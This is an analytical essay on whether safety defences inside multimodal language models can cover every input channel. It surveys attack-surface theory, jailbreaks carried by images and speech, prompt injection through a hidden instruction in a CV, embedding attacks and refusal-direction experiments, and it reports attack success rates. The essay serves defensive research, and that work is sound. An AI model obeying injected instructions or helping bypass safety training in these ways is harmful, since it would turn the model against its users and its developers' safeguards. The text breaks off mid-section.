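# Can safety defences inside a model make robustness independent of the number of input channels?

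## Input channels, attack surface and defences inside the model

Early large language models took in text and produced text. Many now also accept images and speech, read results from search engines, databases and other tools, and keep notes from one conversation to the next. Each route by which content reaches a model is an input channel. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons. Anyone who wants to defeat that training, or make a model act against its user's interests, usually has to send something through one of these channels.

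A common view in computer security is that more input channels make a system easier to attack. The counterargument is that content from every channel becomes vectors of numbers that pass through the same internal layers of the model, so a safeguard in those layers might cover all channels at once, including any that engineers add later. The older literature on attack surfaces contains ideas that support both positions.

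### Attack surface

A system's attack surface is, roughly, the set of places where an attacker can feed input into it. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing compared versions of an operating system by counting opportunities for attack, because a count of known bugs leaves out the ones nobody has found. For Windows they counted 20 kinds of opportunity, including open network sockets, enabled guest accounts and services that run by default, and gave each kind a weight. An open socket added 1.0 to the total, and a named pipe, which is a connection between programs, added 0.8. A new channel can only increase such a total, and they stated explicitly that more channels mean a larger attack surface.

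Four years later Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, turned the rule into a theorem. They describe a system by three sets: M, the pieces of code through which data enters or leaves; C, the channels; and I, the stored items, such as files and cookies, through which an attacker can pass data to the system or get data out of it. (An AI model's stored memory would belong in I.) System A has a larger attack surface than system B if A's sets contain everything in B's and at least one of them contains something more. A potential attack is any sequence of steps in which data crosses the system's boundary. Then, everything else being equal,

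attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B).

Every sequence possible against B is also possible against A, and A's added channel allows at least one more.

This is weaker than it sounds, because a potential attack need not succeed. Manadhata and colleagues warn that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. To estimate risk, they give each channel c a probability p(c) that the code receiving data from it has an exploitable flaw, and add up p(c) · r(c) over all channels, where r(c) is the damage an attacker could do relative to the effort it takes. They then set every p(c) to 1, because nobody can reliably predict which code will be flawed. That is a sensible precaution for the file-transfer servers they measured, but for AI models it assumes an answer to the question in dispute, since a defence inside the model is meant to make p(c) small for all channels together.

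Howard and colleagues described a case where one repair could block attacks through two input channels. In February 2002 Microsoft reported a flaw in MSHTML, the component that displayed web pages in Windows. MSHTML failed to check the length of an embedded object, and an over-long one could run an attacker's code. The browser and the mail program both used MSHTML to display pages, so an attacker could reach the flaw by web or by email, and a correct length check in MSHTML would close both routes. Until users had the repair, though, the email route gave an attacker an extra chance, because a victim who never visited the attacker's website might still open the attacker's email.

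### The argument applied to AI models

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, make the usual argument that multimodal models, which take more than one kind of input, have a larger attack surface. They argue that safety training is commonly strongest for text, so images, audio and video offer other ways to convey or disguise a malicious request. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, divide the danger into three parts: each added kind of input has its own vulnerabilities, attackers can exploit inconsistencies between kinds, and signals that look harmless separately can trigger harmful behaviour in combination. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters that handle several kinds of input, uses the same reasoning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack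 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, extend this reasoning beyond images and sound, arguing that a malicious instruction can come directly from the user, from a retrieved document, from stored memory, or from a tool's output.

The evidence for this includes many successful attacks. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. They treat those counts as a record of what researchers have chosen to study, not a ranking of risk, which seems right. Direct comparisons are more mixed. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) gives success rates for text-only and multimodal attacks on the same models. Against Pixtral Large, in English, text-only attacks succeeded 55.4% of the time and multimodal ones 45.5%. Against Qwen Omni, the figures were 30.5% and 31.9%. A new channel is therefore not always easier to attack than text, but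 this does little to weaken the argument, because an attacker who finds text easier can keep using it.

Jain and colleagues also observe that a single language-processing core generates the answers whatever the input. This worries them because a weakness in the handling of audio alone can compromise the whole system. People who place their hopes in internal defences also start from this shared core.

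### How each channel enters the model

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table gives each token an embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. The embeddings then go through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer updates the vector at every position, first by drawing in information from other positions (attention) and then by transforming each vector separately. If h stands for all the vectors entering a layer, the layer's output in simplified form is h + F(h), where F is a function learned in training.

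A model's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The vector of activations at a given layer and token is an internal representation, also called a latent or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 steps, and a defence could read or alter the internal representations at each step.

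Images and sound have no tokens to look up, and engineers have found two main ways round this. In an adapter-based model, a separate network called an encoder first turns the picture or recording into a set of vectors. A smaller network, the projector or adapter, then maps those vectors into the space of the text embeddings. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, set out the steps for speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes text, images, audio and video:

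- The software converts the sound wave into a sequence of acoustic frames, in practice usually a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment.
- The encoder and projector turn the frames into m vectors, each with the same number of entries, d, as a text embedding.
- The model joins these to the n embeddings of the accompanying text, so that its first layer receives one sequence of n + m vectors.

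After projection, the same layers process all inputs. Developers typically train the encoder and projector first, keeping the language model fixed, so that these parts learn to map audio into the embedding space the model has already learned from text. They later train all the parts together. A projected vector has the same number of dimensions as a word embedding, but it need not match the embedding of any actual word.

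Some older voice systems avoided this issue by transcribing the recording with speech recognition and giving the language model only the transcript.

The other design is early fusion, in which developers train the model from scratch on mixed text and images, both represented as tokens from one shared vocabulary. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) studied Chameleon, an openly available family of early-fusion models, in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. Chameleon's image tokeniser encodes each picture as 1,024 vectors and replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list. The model then looks up embeddings for those entries as it would for words.

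An attacker who has a copy of an adapter-based model can compute a gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use it to improve the image step by step. In Chameleon, which uses early fusion, the replacement step breaks this calculation because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the chosen entry unchanged. Rando and colleagues got around this by training a small network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate the replacement step smoothly, so early fusion made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

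Tool outputs and stored memory need no special machinery when they consist of text. The software around the model inserts them into the context, the sequence of tokens that the model reads before it answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools, as a loop in which the software acts on the model's output and returns the result to the model as further context. A web page that an agent fetches can therefore consist of exactly the same tokens as a message that the user types. The difference between these channels is who can write to them. If a tool returns a picture, the picture goes through the encoder or the image tokeniser like any other. The vectors that images and audio produce may differ from those that text produces, which is a separate problem for anyone designing a defence.

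### Kinds of attack and levels of access

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the model will read, to turn it against the user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The model has no built-in way to mark the recruiter's request as an instruction and the CV as data, because both are just tokens from which it predicts the next one.

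In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in the CV case the user is the victim and the attacker may never touch the system. Usage varies somewhat. NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for users' attempts to override the application developer's instructions, and reserves "indirect" for cases like the CV. The categories also overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak can be the goal of an injection, though attackers also use injections to steal data or misuse tools.

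Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attempts or target requests for which the attack obtains the harmful result. Rando and colleagues, for instance, took 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, and used one model to judge whether each answer was unsafe and another to judge whether it was a refusal. Chameleon gave unsafe answers to 2 of the requests (2.5%) with no attack and to 57 (71.3%) with an image optimised for each request. Such figures depend on the requests, the judge and the number of tries the attacker gets, so two papers' percentages are seldom directly comparable.

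They depend even more on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can use them to compute gradients and inspect internal representations. The attacker can also run an embedding attack, which optimises the vectors that enter the first layer instead of using real words. With black-box access, as with most commercial services, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access lies between the two. For example, if a company keeps its language model private but uses an image encoder that anyone can download, an attacker can prepare images against the encoder alone. Of the 65 studies surveyed by Jain and colleagues, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box, 4 assume gray-box, and 9 cover more than one level.

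The Chameleon experiments show how much the assumption can change a result. The 71.3% came from runs in which the researchers left their shortcut in place of the model's own image tokeniser. When they sent the same images through the ordinary route, as someone uploading a picture would have to, the rate fell to 47.5%. For a second version of the shortcut, which mapped images straight into the embedding space, the rate was 70.0% with it in place and 0.0% without it. The higher figures give information about the model's internal weaknesses, but only the lower ones measure what an uploaded picture achieved.

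Attacks also differ in whether they are designed with knowledge of the defence. A fixed attack is an existing method or set of inputs that researchers run unchanged against the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the designer knows the defence and looks for a way round it. This doesn't require access to the weights, because someone with black-box access who knows how a filter works can send thousands of variations and keep whatever gets furthest. A defence that does well against fixed attacks may have learned to stop little beyond those particular inputs. NIST cautions more generally that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

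### Where defences sit

Refusal training trains the model on examples to decline harmful requests itself. An input filter checks content before the model acts on it. An output filter checks what the model has produced, whichever channel the request came through. A representation-level defence operates between input and output by changing, training on or reading the model's internal representations.

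Of these, input filters most clearly depend on the channel. One simple filter rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning text that is improbable under a language model, and it can catch the near-gibberish that automated text attacks tend to produce. Rando and colleagues measured this on Chameleon. Text attacks raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51 over a clean prompt, while prompts with attack images were 1.14 to 1.21 below prompts with ordinary pictures. A filter set to catch the text attacks would have let the images through. Developers can build filters that read several kinds of input, and *Omni-UBench* tests them, but such a filter still has to handle every kind of input the model accepts.

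Output filters already provide some of the independence from the number of input channels that people hope to get from internal defences. But according to NIST, the filter is usually another language model, which attackers can also fool and which may fail on the same cases as the model it monitors. Representation-level defences act earlier, on the internal states from which the model produces its answer. Circuit breakers, for example, train a model to divert internal states that lead to harmful output, so that generation breaks down. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while an adversary directly perturbs its internal states.

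## The argument that one internal defence can cover every channel

Researchers developed circuit breakers and latent adversarial training mainly because nobody can list in advance all the attacks a model will face. These defences apply to input channels too, because a new channel brings attacks that nobody has listed yet.

### How its proponents put it

Input filters reduce a model's exposure to attacks, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks, removes particular vulnerabilities. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead wanted to remove the model's ability to produce harmful output. They think refusal training leaves the harmful internal states in place, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. They argue that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent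 of any attack capable of eliciting it", so they call their method attack-agnostic. If they are right, a developer only has to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, rather than find every input that could elicit them.

They also point out that an attacker has to fool an image classifier only once but has to keep a language model complying throughout its answer, which gives the defence many chances to interrupt.

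Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, start from the problem that a model has far too many possible inputs to search. They argue that as information moves through the layers, the model compresses it into more abstract and structured features, which it uses to reach an answer. An adversary who can alter these features directly may trigger a failure without finding an input that causes it, and developers can then train the failure away. Casper and colleagues use this internal adversary in training to stand in for attacks nobody has thought of yet, and do not expect real attackers to be able to alter the features directly.

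*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses an earlier version of this idea, Paul Christiano's proposal to train models on pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of inputs (such as "an input that contains X") rather than actual inputs. Christiano set two conditions. It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if it behaves unacceptably on one, the adversary must be able to find it easily. These conditions trade off against each other, because an adversary with more freedom is more likely to find a real problem but also more likely to demand something no useful model could do.

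Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to input channels most directly, in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They accept much of the usual argument that more channels mean a larger attack surface, and add that developers cannot collect safety examples for every combination of inputs. But in the models they studied, all inputs end up in the language model's embedding space, which they call an "information bottleneck". So they tried unlearning with text alone. Unlearning trains a model to lose a particular behaviour without retraining it from scratch. They changed only the language model, not the image encoder or projector. Their training works on the model's answers, so it is not strictly a representation-level defence, but the reason to expect it to carry over to images is the same as for one.

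Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, give a newer version at the level of single neurons. Separately for text, images and audio, they looked for neurons that are highly active on harmful requests and not on ordinary ones. They then kept only the neurons that appeared on all three lists:

US = BS^T ∩ BS^I ∩ BS^A,

where BS^T, BS^I and BS^A are the lists for text, images and audio, and US is the "universal" set. They describe this set as a shared mechanism that handles harmful content irrespective of the kind of input. That is a natural reading, but an intersection only finds what the channels have in common. For one defence to cover every channel, nothing important can lie outside the intersection.

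### Four premises

The argument needs all of the following:

1. Content from every channel passes through the same internal representations.
2. To produce harmful output, the model must pass through an internal state belonging to a set that developers can identify.
3. The defence blocks every state in that set.
4. What counts as harmful is the same whichever channel the request came through.

Whether channels share representations depends partly on how the model is built. In adapter-based and early-fusion models, the same layers process everything, as the previous section described. Some other models bring in image vectors through extra attention layers placed further in, so a defence in the layers before those would have no access to the image. Even when all content goes through the same layers, a picture of a weapon and the word for it may produce noticeably different vectors. There may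 be a modality offset, a systematic shift in internal states caused by the type of input rather than its meaning. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. In ten vision-language models, about five directions in activation space captured safety behaviour for text, but at least 50 were needed for images.

The harmful states must be identifiable because a defence has to tell them apart from harmless ones. If the two overlap, developers must either leave some harmful states untouched or break some ordinary answers, which is Christiano's difficulty again. *TERM* (2026) plots activations in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Different families of jailbreak are spread over several regions of the plots, and some lie close to harmless inputs. The plots are only suggestive, because they reduce thousands of dimensions to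 two or three, and states that overlap in a plot may be separable in the full space.

The argument's most demanding premise is that the defence covers all of a model's harmful internal states. Nobody has a list of these states, so developers train on example texts and hope the training generalises. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that how well this works depends largely on how precisely the examples elicit those states. The phrase "a well-defined set of outputs" understates the problem, because even if a developer can define harmful outputs exactly, training on a sample of them may not block every internal route to the rest.

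The argument assumes a fixed definition of harm, and Zou and colleagues limit their claim to content that a model should never produce, in single-turn conversations. They exclude, for example, an attacker who makes a model mislabel a picture, because no label is harmful in itself and a circuit breaker would have nothing to detect. The assumption fits requests for weapon designs well, but it fits an instruction to forward an email badly, because the same instruction is fine when it comes from the user and may be theft when it comes from a web page.

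### When an attack exists

The premises are easier to test against each other with some notation. Take one fixed model. To keep things simple, let a single "state" stand for the whole series of activations that the model goes through while answering, so that a defence blocks a state if it interrupts the answer at any step. Then let

- R_i be the reachable states of channel i, meaning those that inputs through it can produce;
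- H be the harmful states, from which the model without the defence would go on to produce the harmful output;
- D be the states that the defence blocks.

H \ D is then the set of harmful states that the defence misses. If the attacker uses one channel at a time, an attack exists exactly when

(R_1 ∪ R_2 ∪ … ∪ R_n) ∩ (H \ D) ≠ ∅,

that is, when at least one channel reaches at least one harmful state that the defence misses.

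Real attackers can also use channels together. Suppose a harmful state requires some internal quantity to reach 10, and that text alone can push it to 6 and an image alone can push it to 6. Neither is enough, but the two together might reach 12. Attacks of this sort exist. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing model safety, describes attacks that split a request between an image and a text, and Yu and colleagues report that defences built for one kind of input fail against images and audio used jointly. So the union of the R_i is too small. Write R(C) for all the states an attacker can produce with the set of channels C, in any combination. The corrected condition is

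R(C) ∩ (H \ D) ≠ ∅.

An attacker can always leave a channel unused, so R(C) never shrinks when C grows. This is the attack-surface theorem of Manadhata and colleagues applied inside the model, and shared representations do not contradict it. It assumes that the model stays the same, but teaching a text model to read images changes its weights, which could make R, H and D larger or smaller. If no attack was possible before, a new channel makes one possible only if it lets the attacker reach a state in H \ D. Extra channels are therefore harmless if the defence misses nothing, or if they happen not to reach what it misses. Zou and colleagues rely on the defence missing very little. Nobody has offered a general reason to expect new channels to avoid the gaps.

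How far do channels really differ in reach? Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, settle one extreme case, in which the attacker controls the input vectors directly. In most current transformers each step inside a layer has the form x + f(LN(x)), where LN, layer normalisation, rescales its input to a limited size. To get a chosen output y, the attacker needs an x that satisfies

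x = y − f(LN(x)).

Because LN limits the size of what goes into f, the right-hand side stays within a fixed distance of y for every x. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a solution exists. The same holds for sequences of vectors and for many stacked layers, so for any set of vectors at a given layer, some input vectors produce it. Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2, a model from 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

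This theorem seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, who say that real inputs cannot produce every internal state because the mappings between layers usually do not cover every state. The mappings do cover every state for this very common type of layer. But their conclusion still holds for text, since someone typing can supply only the embeddings of real tokens, and the theorem does not apply to prompts made of tokens or to answers that the model generates one token at a time. The theorem also does not show how hard it is to find the input vectors that produce a given state.

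Image inputs are less restricted than typed text but more restricted than freely chosen vectors. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), a paper on adapting models to new tasks rather than on attacks, explains that each input vector in a written prompt must exactly match a real word, while a freely chosen vector can lie anywhere. In an adapter-based model, images do not have to match words, but the encoder and projector still limit which vectors they can produce. Neither images nor text is guaranteed to reach everything the other can.

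If every channel feeds vectors into a model's first layer, an attacker who chooses those vectors freely can produce any input that a combination of text, pictures and sound of the same total length could. So if a defence stopped every possible embedding attack, the number of such channels would not matter. This makes embedding attacks useful for testing, and Zou and colleagues use them as a proxy for the worst case. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper compares tests of this kind to designing a building for five times its maximum load. The comparison is good, except that an engineer can measure a load, whereas a failed embedding attack may only mean that the search was not good enough.

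Reach also depends on how much the attacker can send. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrow the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state. They define R^k(x₀) as the set of outputs that someone can get from a language model by adding at most k tokens to a text x₀. Their sets contain outputs, not internal states, but the idea carries over. With 10 tokens or fewer, they could make the model predict the true next token of a Wikipedia passage at least 97% of the time. Sometimes four tokens or fewer were enough to turn one of the least likely continuations into the most likely. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, notes that the theoretical limits on reach loosen as the input gets longer. An image may therefore help an attacker partly by adding length. It adds 1,024 tokens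 to Chameleon's input, while the text attack that Rando and colleagues used for comparison had 20 tokens.

### An example with ten kinds of harmful state

Suppose a model has ten kinds of harmful state and accepts only text. Its developers install an internal defence and then consider adding images.

| Kinds the defence blocks | What reaches the tenth kind | Effect of adding images |
|---|---|---|
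| All ten | Makes no difference | None |
| Nine | Only images | Opens an attack |
| Nine | Only text and images together | Opens an attack |
| Nine | Text already does | Can change only the cost |
| Nine | Nothing | None |

If the defence blocks all ten kinds, the proponents are right, and developers can add images, audio and anything else that feeds the same states. The other rows all have 90% coverage, but the effect of adding images ranges from nothing to a completely new attack. To predict that effect, developers need to know both the coverage and which channels reach the remaining 10%.

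Even where text already reaches the tenth kind, adding images can make an attack practical. Suppose an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get there by text and 50 with an image, and the service suspends accounts after 100 attempts. The images then make the attack possible, even though they add no state that text could not in principle reach. The formula can account for this by counting only the states that an attacker can reach within a given budget, much as Bhargava and colleagues do with k. Images would then add any state that they bring within the budget and text does not. The difference in effort can be large. Rando and colleagues estimated that optimising an image against Chameleon took about a third of the computation of an equivalent text attack.

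### What "independent of the number of channels" can mean

Someone who says that internal defences make safety independent of the number of channels could be making any of these claims:

- *No separate training.* A defence trained on some channels also works on the others, so developers do not need safety examples for each one.
- *Equal success rates.* Attacks succeed equally often through every channel.
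- *No added worst case.* Giving attackers another channel never improves the best attack they can mount.

Let W(C) be the highest success rate that an attacker with a given budget can achieve using the channels in C. Adding a channel can't lower W, because the attacker can ignore it. The last claim, "no added worst case", means that adding a channel doesn't raise W either. It is the only one of the claims that contradicts the usual argument that more channels give attackers more to exploit.

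Most of the published evidence concerns whether each channel needs its own safety training. Chakraborty and colleagues found that unlearning on text alone reduced the success rates of attacks that combined images with text to below 8%. Rando and colleagues reported that circuit breakers trained only on text also worked against images. *OmniGuard* (2025), a safety filter for text, images, video and audio, did well on each kind of input after training on the other three, which the paper attributes to "modality-invariant" representations of safety. These results are valuable because multimodal safety data is expensive to collect. Zou and colleagues did not test whether separate training is needed, because they added image examples when they trained their image model and function-call examples when they trained their agent.

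Even if a defence needs no separate training for a new channel, that channel can still be dangerous. In the ten-state example, suppose the developers trained only on text and their defence blocks the same nine kinds of state whether text or an image leads to them. The defence has carried over perfectly to images, but if only images can reach the tenth kind, adding them still opens an attack.

Equal success rates do not rule this out either. If text attacks succeed on five of 100 harmful requests and image attacks succeed on five others, each channel has a success rate of 5%, but an attacker who can use both gets 10 answers instead of five. This could happen with a defence trained only on text, so even the two claims together do not imply that the worst case stays the same. Images can also add nothing to what the attacker can get when the rates are unequal, for example if text attacks succeed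 on five requests and image attacks succeed on two of those same five. The averages for Pixtral Large in the previous section therefore cannot show whether its image channel is safe to have. Answering that would require knowing whether the multimodal attacks worked on requests where text attacks had failed.

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) report something close to a real case in *One Modality to Forget Them All*. They repeated the unlearning experiment on three vision-language models with different designs, and in both directions. Unlearning on text carried over almost completely to harmful images, where attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time. Unlearning on images carried over less well to text, where attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time. They then submitted the forbidden requests as pictures of written text and recovered up to 58–69% of the suppressed behaviour, although the models refused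 the same requests when typed. The defence had transferred from text to images by the usual measure, but an attacker with no special skill or access could still recover most of the harmful behaviour through the image channel.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Strengthening their universal neurons in a Qwen model reduced the success rate of text attacks from 1.8% to 0.4%, and of attacks combining text with images from 51.2% to 12.2%, on the same benchmark. Attacks with images still succeeded far more often than text attacks.

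Neither experiment fully proves that images made the worst case worse, because the text attacks were not the strongest available. A determined attacker might have found wording that recovered as much as the images did, in which case the images only made the attack easier. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to compare the best attack they can find with the extra channel against the best without it, using the same defended model, requests and budget.

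## Whether text, images and audio share the same internal representations

A safeguard built for text can work on images or speech only if content with the same meaning produces similar internal states in every format, which sharing layers does not guarantee. Researchers have compared these states directly and have also altered them to see whether the model's answers change. Speech does fairly well in these tests, at least in some models, while images do worse.

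### How far answers to speech can differ from answers to text

Suppose someone types a set of requests and then has software read the same requests aloud. At a given layer, the typed requests produce one distribution of internal states, P_text, and the spoken ones produce another, P_audio. Chen and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) = the average of ln(P_audio(z) / P_text(z)) over the states z that speech produces.

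The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as speech produces more states that text hardly ever produces. Chen and colleagues proved that if it is at most d, then

|P(unsafe answer to speech) − P(unsafe answer to text)| ≤ √(d/2).

To prove this, let f(z) be the probability that the model gives an unsafe answer from state z. The same later layers process z whichever channel it came from, so f is the same function for speech and text. The chance of an unsafe answer is the average of f, over P_audio for speech and over P_text for text. Because f always lies between 0 and 1, these averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance between P_audio and P_text, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of states. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(d/2).

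Imagine a model with only two states, A and B, that always gives an unsafe answer from B and never from A. If text leads to B 10% of the time and speech leads to B 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.51. The bound allows the rates of unsafe answers for text and speech to differ by up to 0.51, and they actually differ by 0.40.

A divergence of 0.02 limits the gap to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 0.5 limits it to 50. At 2 the limit is 100 points, which gives no information because two probabilities can't differ by more than that. Chen and colleagues treat 2 as the threshold for alignment between channels, but the bound is nearly useless even below that threshold, since a divergence of 1.9 allows a gap of 97 points.

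They estimated the divergence at the final layer of two models that accept speech, using three kinds of text jailbreak. PAP words a harmful request persuasively, AutoDAN-Turbo uses a language model to discover and refine attack strategies, and ReNeLLM disguises the request as another task, such as editing code. The scores below, which range from 0 to 1, measure how specific and convincing the harmful answers were. The theorem also applies to these scores, because its proof holds for any quantity between 0 and 1.

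| Model | Jailbreak | Estimated divergence | Largest gap the bound allows | Score when typed | Score when spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.94 | 0.33 |
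| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.68 | 0.21 |

All the results fall within the bound, and PAP on the Qwen model comes close to it. ReNeLLM probably does badly in speech because its prompts depend on brackets and line breaks, which speech software drops or garbles, so the spoken version no longer means quite the same thing.

I would not lean too hard on the exact divergences, though.

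The method reduces each state to 15 numbers, then trains a simple classifier to tell speech from text. Discarding dimensions can only lower the estimated divergence, so the true figure for PAP may be well above 0.02. The estimates also track the results only loosely. On the Qwen model, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lost almost the same amount when spoken (0.25 and 0.26), although their estimated divergences were 0.22 and 3.33.

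### Text jailbreaks also work when read aloud

If speech and text produce similar internal states, weaknesses carry over between them along with safeguards. Chen and colleagues call this the alignment curse. They tested five models on 100 harmful requests. Requests with no jailbreak scored 0.04 on average when typed and 0.05 when spoken, so the models' refusals worked in both channels. The three text jailbreaks averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 when typed, and between 0.45 and 0.70 when software read them aloud. The best of four attacks designed for speech averaged 0.62.

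They also considered an attacker who can only speak to the target, as with many voice assistants. They developed jailbreaks on Qwen3-Omni, kept those that scored at least 0.75 and played them to four other models. PAP averaged 0.71, against 0.27 for the better of two attacks that use speech alone.

These results suggest that text jailbreaks also threaten voice-only services. They are weaker evidence that adding speech makes a text model less safe, because typed jailbreaks succeeded more often on average than spoken ones. An attacker who can type would often have no reason to speak, unless a filter checks only the typed input.

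The same theorem gives a guarantee for defences. If unsafe answers to text have probability at most ε, then

P(unsafe answer to speech) ≤ ε + √(d/2).

With ε = 0.02 and d = 0.02, speech could still produce unsafe answers 12% of the time. Guaranteeing that speech is at most one percentage point worse than text would require a divergence of no more than 0.0002, a hundredth of the smallest value in the table. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small probabilities, which matter to a defender because an attacker who can try hundreds of times can exploit them.

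It also assumes that each recording has the same meaning as a paired text. An attacker's recording may not meet this assumption, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover signal-level attacks, which manipulate the sound itself and may break the alignment between speech and text. Tone of voice may also matter. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that in Qwen2-Audio, neutral speech has an average position of +0.42 along a direction associated with refusal, while panicked speech averages −0.31, though the paper treats this analysis as exploratory.

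The theorem compares averages over two sets of inputs, but the worst-case claim about added channels concerns the single most effective input an attacker can find, which may lie far outside both sets.

### The refusal signal in audio models

Similar states are useful to a defence only if the model uses them in similar ways. Researchers can test this with a refusal direction, which they find in activation space by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average state for harmful ones. Adding this direction to a state tends to make the model refuse, and removing it tends to make the model comply.

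Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used this method to find which parts of five audio models affect the refusal of spoken requests. They turned 588 harmful and 588 harmless requests into synthetic speech, removed the direction at one place at a time and measured the refusal margin, which compares the model's preference for opening words typical of refusal with its preference for those typical of compliance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin for harmful speech was 6.85. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered it by 7.10, while removing the corresponding direction at the projector lowered it by 0.013.

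When applied to speech, a direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect of one computed from speech itself. The reverse transfer, from speech to text, reached 73%. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 means they point the same way. Foo and Lee also tested spoken paraphrases to check that the transfer didn't depend on shared wording, and 75% of the effect remained.

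This is good evidence for a shared refusal mechanism, but it has some limits. All the recordings were synthetic readings of written prompts, so the model may have transcribed them internally, and it could respond differently to sounds that a transcript can't capture. The harmless prompts also came from templates, and when Foo and Lee used more natural ones, the effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79. A lower margin also doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA's.

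Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, likewise found that they could weaken refusal by intervening in the shared language model, but not in the image and audio encoders or projectors they tested.

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found less symmetry between speech and text in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. Directions computed from speech failed to make the models safer, while a direction computed from written refusals worked. One of the speech directions pointed from harmful speech to harmless speech. Its failure is less informative, because adding it moved harmful requests towards states that the model normally answers. But a direction from answered harmful speech to refused harmful speech also failed, which suggests that text gives a cleaner signal in these models.

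How a system represents speech also depends on how its encoder is connected to the language model, so two systems with the same language model can treat speech differently. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Omni with Audio Flamingo 3, which uses a language model of the same type and size. Speech and text representations overlap in Qwen2.5-Omni, but in Audio Flamingo 3 speech lands far from the region where the language model learned to refuse text.

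### Applying text refusal directions to images and video

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether refusal directions computed only from text also work on images and video. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions, kept those that the model refused or accepted as expected, and computed the direction at the last position of the input. They then changed each state h to

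h + α⟨h, r⟩r,

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, ⟨h, r⟩ is how far h lies along it, and α sets the strength. This exaggerates whatever tendency is already there. A state on the refusal side moves further towards refusal, and a state on the other side moves further towards acceptance.

Using a direction computed without any images made the model refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones in most layers of the first three models tested. But it also caused many false alarms. At layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of safe images.

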